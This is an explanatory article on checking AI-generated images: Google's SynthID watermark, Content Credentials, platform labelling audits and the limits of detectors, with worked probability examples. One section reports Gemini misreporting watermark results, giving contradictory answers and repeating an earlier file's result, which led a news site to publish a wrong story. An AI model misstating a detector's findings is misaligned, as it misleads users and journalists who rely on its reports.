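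The harm to the person who discloses is clearer. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Similarly, in a news experiment by Adena and colleagues, readers who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the picture was a real photograph. That comparison is weaker evidence than the rest of their experiment, because readers who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect it of using AI.

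When Google put the sparkle on nearly everyone's pictures, people revealed nothing about themselves by leaving it there. Now that they can turn it off, those who keep it accept a small loss of trust that others avoid. Some honest users will turn it off for that reason, even if they don't mind how it looks.

### How much AI slop circulates

Nobody has a good count of AI slop, partly because "slop" is a judgement of quality and researchers count AI content of every kind. Google's SynthID totals don't help much either, since they count what people generate, much of which may never reach a public feed.

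The audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues is the best recent measurement. Of the 400 posts from searches on public affairs that they checked by hand, 43 (11 percent) were deepfakes under the European Commission's broad definition. Only 14 of those 43 had a platform's AI label. Across the whole hand-checked sample, the deepfakes with view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

For the full set of 10,722 posts, the researchers could count only the labels:

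| Platform | Posts with an AI label, all searches | Posts with an AI label, public affairs searches | Labels visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 34% | 19% | 60% |
| TikTok | 21% | 11% | 100% |
| YouTube | 12% | 5% | 82% |
| X | 5% | 1% | 100% |

A low figure here can mean that a platform has little AI content or that it fails to label most of it. X labelled only 7 of 17 test uploads, so its 1 percent figure almost certainly understates how much AI content it has.

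In June 2025 the research organisation AI Forensics found AI content in roughly a quarter of the top Instagram and TikTok search results for common hashtags on everyday subjects. Over 80 percent of that content was photorealistic, according to its report *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*. The difference between this figure of a quarter and the later 11 percent doesn't show a decline, because the first counts all AI content and the second only deepfakes, and they come from different kinds of search.

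None of these figures links the amount of slop to visible marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that newer posts were more likely to have an AI label, but they point out that this could reflect more AI content, better detection or more disclosure by creators. They collected the posts about two weeks after Google's announcement, which was too early to see much of an effect.

The change probably won't add much to the volume of AI slop. It doesn't make pictures cheaper or faster to generate, and anyone who wanted to mass-produce them without a visible mark could already use another company's generator. If plain labels barely affect sharing, removing a faint one shouldn't bring slop accounts many more clicks. Gizmodo has a stronger case that the change makes AI pictures harder to recognize than that it increases their number.

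Comparing countries could test the claim about quantity. Flow keeps the visible mark in India, South Korea and Vietnam, and Gemini probably does too. If the mark had been limiting the amount of slop, Gemini pictures should have multiplied faster after 14 August in countries where people can switch it off than in those three. Google could best make this comparison because it can scan for SynthID on a scale that outside researchers can't.

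## August to December 2026: checking an image that has no visible mark

Someone who doubts a picture with no sparkle watermark can still check it for free. The check starts with the file itself, because a bad copy can make the later steps unreliable. It then moves to the file's Content Credentials, to SynthID and finally to earlier copies of the picture.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
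|---|---|---|
| Trusted Content Credentials that record AI use | The signer's software used AI on this file | Whether the caption is true |
| Invalid Content Credentials | The file has a record that Gemini can't accept | Whether the cause is tampering, an unsupported format or a software fault |
| No Content Credentials | Almost nothing | Everything |
| SynthID found | AI from Google, or from a partner if the tool covers it, made or edited at least part of the picture | How much of the picture is AI |
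| SynthID not found | Google's AI is a less likely source | Other companies' AI, heavy editing |
| A copy older than the event | The caption is false | Who made the picture, and how |

### The file and its signed record

A forwarded picture is often a screenshot or a re-saved copy, which has probably lost its C2PA metadata. The checker should ask the sender where the picture came from and download the earliest version available, without re-saving it in an editor. On its help page for checking media, Google also suggests looking at ordinary camera metadata, such as the camera model, date and settings. This also requires the original file, and anyone can change camera metadata because it isn't signed.

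If only a screenshot is available, Google recommends cropping it tightly around the picture and advises against uploading a collage. The rest of the screen contains no watermark, so leaving it in presumably makes the picture's watermark harder to detect.

Gemini can read Content Credentials on the web and in its Android app, and Google says the iPhone app will follow. Gemini's answer shows which company signed the credentials, for example "Info by Google LLC", and can summarise the edit history and any use of AI.

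An error message here is weaker evidence of tampering than it may seem. Gemini supports only records that use version 2.2 or later of the format and come from products on C2PA's list of conforming products, so a genuine record from an older program can cause an error. A bug in the software that made the file can also produce a record that Gemini can't interpret.

Google warns that Content Credentials can't show whether a file is "definitely AI-generated". That is sensible advice in general, because a record is only as reliable as its signer. But there is little reason to doubt a record that Google signed and that lists Google's AI as the source. With such a record, the check on the burning bridge image could end there.

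### Asking Gemini or Google Search

More often the file has no record, and the next step is to look for SynthID. The checker uploads the picture to Gemini and asks, for instance, whether Google AI created or edited it. This requires signing in with a personal account or a qualifying work account. Gemini takes one file at a time, of up to 100 MB, and Google sets further limits for each type of file:

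| | Images | Videos | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks in any 24 hours | About 10 | About 10, up to 5 minutes in total | About 10, up to 3 hours in total |
| Length of each file | — | Under 90 seconds | Under 1 hour |

The limit of ten images a day is plenty for a curious person, but a newsroom could reach it within minutes of an earthquake. A bigger limitation is that Gemini recognises only SynthID marks from Google's own AI tools, though other companies now use SynthID too.

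Running the check through a chatbot has caused problems. When Google launched it in November 2025, Kohli and Richardson explained that Gemini would look for the watermark and "use its own reasoning" in its reply. The user therefore gets the detector's result through a language model, which can misreport it.

In January, The Intercept (2026) used Gemini to check a White House photograph of an arrested activist, Levy Armstrong, in tears. Gemini's response was that someone had manipulated the image with Google's AI, and the news site published a story about it. When its journalists repeated the test on the same image, they got different results.

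In July, the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found a possible cause for some contradictions of this kind. Gemini had first reported a SynthID watermark in a video, then reported none in later chats. Further tests suggested that Gemini kept returning the result for the first file in a chat, even after the user uploaded a different one and asked again.

Starting a new chat for every file takes little effort and guards against that fault, if it still exists. It also helps to ask about SynthID by name and check that the reply addresses the watermark. If Gemini mentions only odd shadows or strange hands, the reply is only an opinion about how the picture looks.

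People can also check an image through Google Search instead of the chatbot. Tom's Guide lists "About this image", Lens and AI Mode as places where Google shows what it knows about a picture's origin. *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, gives an example. Full Fact ran a reverse image search on a picture of a supposed event in Birmingham, and the "about" section showed the words "Made with Google AI".

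That wording is slightly too strong. Google told Full Fact that the watermark can't show whether AI generated a whole new image or only modified an existing one. If the bridge picture has SynthID, the fire may be fake, or someone may have used Gemini to remove a lamp post from a real photograph of a fire.

### A detector for several companies

In May 2026 Google announced that OpenAI, NVIDIA, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs were adopting SynthID. At first this did little to help people check a picture of unknown origin, because a careful person had to try both Gemini and OpenAI's checking page. Simons (2026) points out in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that Gemini detected only Google's marks, and OpenAI's page detected only the SynthID marks of OpenAI's tools.

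On 7 October, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a public website, SynthID Detector, for checking media from Google and its partners. Google had been testing the detector with journalists and researchers since 2025. It recognises SynthID in images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, and Google says Apple will follow "soon". ElevenLabs is not on that list, although it was among the companies adopting the watermark in May.

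Users have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. When Simons asked whether Google might allow checks without one, a representative only repeated the three options. The restriction is odd for a public safety tool, since many people who receive a suspicious picture have good reasons not to link it to their name.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the site accepts 20 file formats, has daily limits and bans bulk checking by software. The site deletes each upload after returning the result but keeps a fingerprint of the file for 24 hours.

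The site gives one of two answers, "Watermark detected" or "Watermark not detected". For video and audio, it also marks the segments that contain the watermark. Google says on the page that the site is "not a general AI detector".

The new site is better than Gemini for checking SynthID because it covers more companies and its fixed answers leave less room for error than a chatbot's. But it doesn't read Content Credentials, so checking those still requires Gemini or another C2PA tool. OpenAI's page checks for both kinds of mark, according to Constantin, but only in images and audio.

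Images from companies outside the SynthID group are harder to check. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, looked at thirteen companies, found detectors for six, and fooled all but one of those detectors. Meta has a checker for images from its own models, but according to Constantin, Reuters found in July that it missed those images once someone had cropped them.

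### Searching for earlier copies

The last step, a reverse image search, doesn't depend on any watermark. It finds other copies of a picture on the web, and if one is older than the event in the caption, the caption is false. This also catches real photographs with false captions, which no AI detector can do.

Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* uses both kinds of evidence. People had shared a picture of a huge crowd as a photograph of a march on 16 May 2026. Full Fact found copies from as early as February and detected SynthID in the image.

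If SynthID had been the only evidence, someone defending the picture could have argued that it was a real photograph of the march, merely sharpened with Google's AI. The February copies ruled that out. They also ruled out a rival claim that the picture showed a Shakira concert in Brazil, because that concert did not take place until 2 May.

A search that finds no earlier copies is much less useful, since neither a new fake nor a new photograph would have any. The checker can then look for other pictures of the same event. If a large bridge really is on fire, dozens of people will have photographed it from different angles.

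### What a missing SynthID means

Google's help page is contradictory about what a negative result means. Google says there that if Gemini detects no SynthID watermark, "it means the image or video wasn't created or edited by Google AI". Further down, it says the watermark usually remains in an altered file but might not be detectable "after many alterations".

If alterations can hide the mark on an image from Google's AI, some images without a detectable mark did come from it, so the flat statement about results can't be true. The page supports only the weaker claim that an image without a detectable mark probably didn't come from Google's AI. How probable that is depends on how much the image has been altered, which the person checking usually doesn't know.

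The SynthID Detector site's wording is more careful. According to Rijo, its FAQ says a negative result doesn't entirely rule out AI and recommends collecting more than one piece of evidence before deciding.

#### An example with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how far a detector result can be trusted. Suppose a fact-checking desk receives 1,000 images, of which 200 come from Google's AI and 800 are ordinary photographs. SynthID is still detectable in 95 percent of the Google images, and the detector wrongly flags one in every 1,000 images that have no watermark.

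The detector finds the mark in 200 × 0.95 = 190 of the Google images. It also flags 800 × 0.001 = 0.8 of the photographs, which means slightly less than one on average. If the result is positive, the chance that the image really came from Google's AI is

190 / (190 + 0.8) = 99.6 percent.

The detector misses 10 Google images and correctly finds nothing in 799.2 photographs. If the result is negative, the chance that the image came from Google's AI is

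10 / (10 + 799.2) = 1.2 percent.

Before the check, that chance was 20 percent, so the negative result has lowered it a lot, though less than Google's flat statement implies. If much heavier editing had left only half the marks detectable, the detector would miss 100 Google images, and the chance after a negative result would be 100 / 899.2, or 11 percent.

Now suppose that half of the 1,000 images come from other companies' AI, without a mark that the tool can read. The desk has 200 images from Google's AI, 500 from other AI systems and 300 photographs. A positive result means the same as before, because there are still 800 images without a readable mark. Among the 809.2 images with a negative result, however, there are now 10 from Google's AI, 499.5 from other AI systems and only 299.7 photographs. The chance that such an image is AI-made is

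(10 + 499.5) / 809.2 = 63 percent.

| Invented mix of 1,000 images | Positive result: chance of Google AI | Negative result: chance of Google AI | Negative result: chance of any AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Google AI, 800 photographs | 99.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| The same, with half the marks lost | 99.2% | 11% | 11% |
| 200 Google AI, 500 other AI, 300 photographs | 99.6% | 1.2% | 63% |

In the mixed collection, 70 percent of the images were AI-made, so a negative result barely changes the chance that an image came from AI. Anyone who took it to mean "real" would be wrong more often than right. In *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, an opinion article in *Time*, Ziv (2026) warns of a false sense of confidence in content marked as genuine. People who treat a negative SynthID result as proof of authenticity make that mistake.

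A detector that covers more companies helps, but a negative result still leaves about even odds that an image is AI-made. Suppose 200 of the 500 other AI images come from OpenAI and their marks survive equally well. The shared detector finds 190 of those too, which leaves 619.4 images with a negative result, of which 319.7, or 52 percent, are AI-made.

#### When a positive result is wrong

With a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, almost all the positive results in the example were correct because 200 of the 1,000 images came from Google's AI. When AI images are rare, the same rate makes a much larger share of the positive results false. If only two of the 1,000 images came from Google's AI, the detector would on average find 1.9 of them and wrongly flag 1.0 of the 998 photographs, so about a third of the positive results would be false.

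False alarms have occurred in practice. On 21 October 2026, two weeks after the public launch, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's SynthID detector had flagged five apparently real images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them said the results were wrong. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

The posters' word doesn't prove that the images were free of AI, since a politician may not know what an assistant did to a picture before it went online. But Google's decision to update the tool suggests that the company found something to fix. Five images are too few to establish an error rate, and Google had already said in the site's FAQ that the system could, very rarely, find a watermark in content that never had one.

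Anyone who accuses a named person of faking an image therefore needs a second piece of evidence, such as a signed record or the photographer's original. In ordinary use, a positive SynthID result is still strong evidence that AI was used to create or edit the picture.

### How much damage SynthID survives

The 95 percent in the example was invented, and the real figure depends on what people do to the images. According to Rijo, when Gowal and colleagues benchmarked the partner version of SynthID, its watermark was still detectable in almost every image after a single harsh edit, compared with 83.37 percent for the next best method.

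Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) reports a test that is closer to what happens when people keep copying a picture. It was published on 29 July, about two weeks before Google's announcement. According to Gizmodo, repeated rounds of degradation made SynthID harder to detect, but the picture was "uselessly blurry by the time that happens".

After everyday copying, a picture that still looks good enough to fool anyone has probably kept its SynthID, unless the image was too plain to hold one. So when a check finds no SynthID, that is stronger evidence that the picture never had one if the picture is sharp than if it is smeared.

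People have also sometimes removed SynthID deliberately, so its absence is weaker evidence when the maker had a motive to hide where the picture came from.

The mark survived outside a laboratory in a fake image from the summer of 2026, which appeared to show the US senator Mitch McConnell in distress in a hospital bed, covered in tubes. He had gone to hospital after an emergency call on 14 June and had mostly stayed out of sight since. The fact-checking site Snopes found SynthID in the image, even though people had been sharing it as screenshots, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

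### Whether platforms do the checking

Most viewers will never run these checks. Constantin reports that people make more than one million verification requests a day through Search, Gemini and Chrome. At that rate, it would take almost 500 years to check each of the 180 billion images and videos that Google has marked. Social platforms can check much more easily, because they already handle every upload and can show the result next to the image.

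Platforms have so far labelled AI content unevenly. Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, covered 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent. TikTok labelled content from its own AI tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

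Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 posts:

| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about one third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and Google had become more consistent about adding C2PA metadata to its output. Whether a post got a label depended on how the journalist had made the content, which device they uploaded it from and which platform they posted it to. An ordinary user can't know the first two, so a missing label is very hard to interpret.

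In a smaller test by Rijsbosch and colleagues in September 2026, platforms labelled every upload from Gemini, which suggests that labelling has improved further, at least for Gemini's output.

These audits counted labels and did not measure whether platforms keep C2PA data. A platform can read the C2PA record before stripping the metadata from an upload. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and helped to build C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. A platform can therefore know that a picture is AI-made without telling its users.

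Platforms also check different parts of an image's metadata for an AI label. According to IPTC, Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Meta had put the label in an ordinary metadata field, which those three platforms apparently don't examine. Gemini and OpenAI put the same information in C2PA metadata, which more platforms check.

Someone checking the bridge picture should therefore take an AI label seriously and ignore the lack of one. The EU's grace period for older AI systems ended on 2 December, so more pictures should now have marks that platforms can read, but the marks won't help viewers unless platforms show them the results.

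### Tracing a fake to the new setting

The McConnell and crowd cases both came before 14 August, while most Gemini users still couldn't turn the sparkle off. Fact-checkers were already relying on SynthID by then. Full Fact has called a video fake because it contained the SynthID watermark. The August change left SynthID, fact-checkers' main tool, in place and gave them more reason to check for it.

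It is much harder to show that the new setting helped a particular fake to spread. SynthID can show that Google's AI was used to make or edit a picture, but not whether the picture ever had a sparkle. If a picture has no sparkle, its maker may have switched the mark off, cropped it out, painted over it or used AI Studio.

If the signed record is intact and the picture has no sparkle, the maker must have used the setting or a Google product that adds no visible mark. But a fact-checker would need the original file to establish this, and fakes that spread widely usually arrive as screenshots or copies without the record. In most cases, the fact-checker won't be able to tell whether the maker switched the sparkle off or someone cropped it out.
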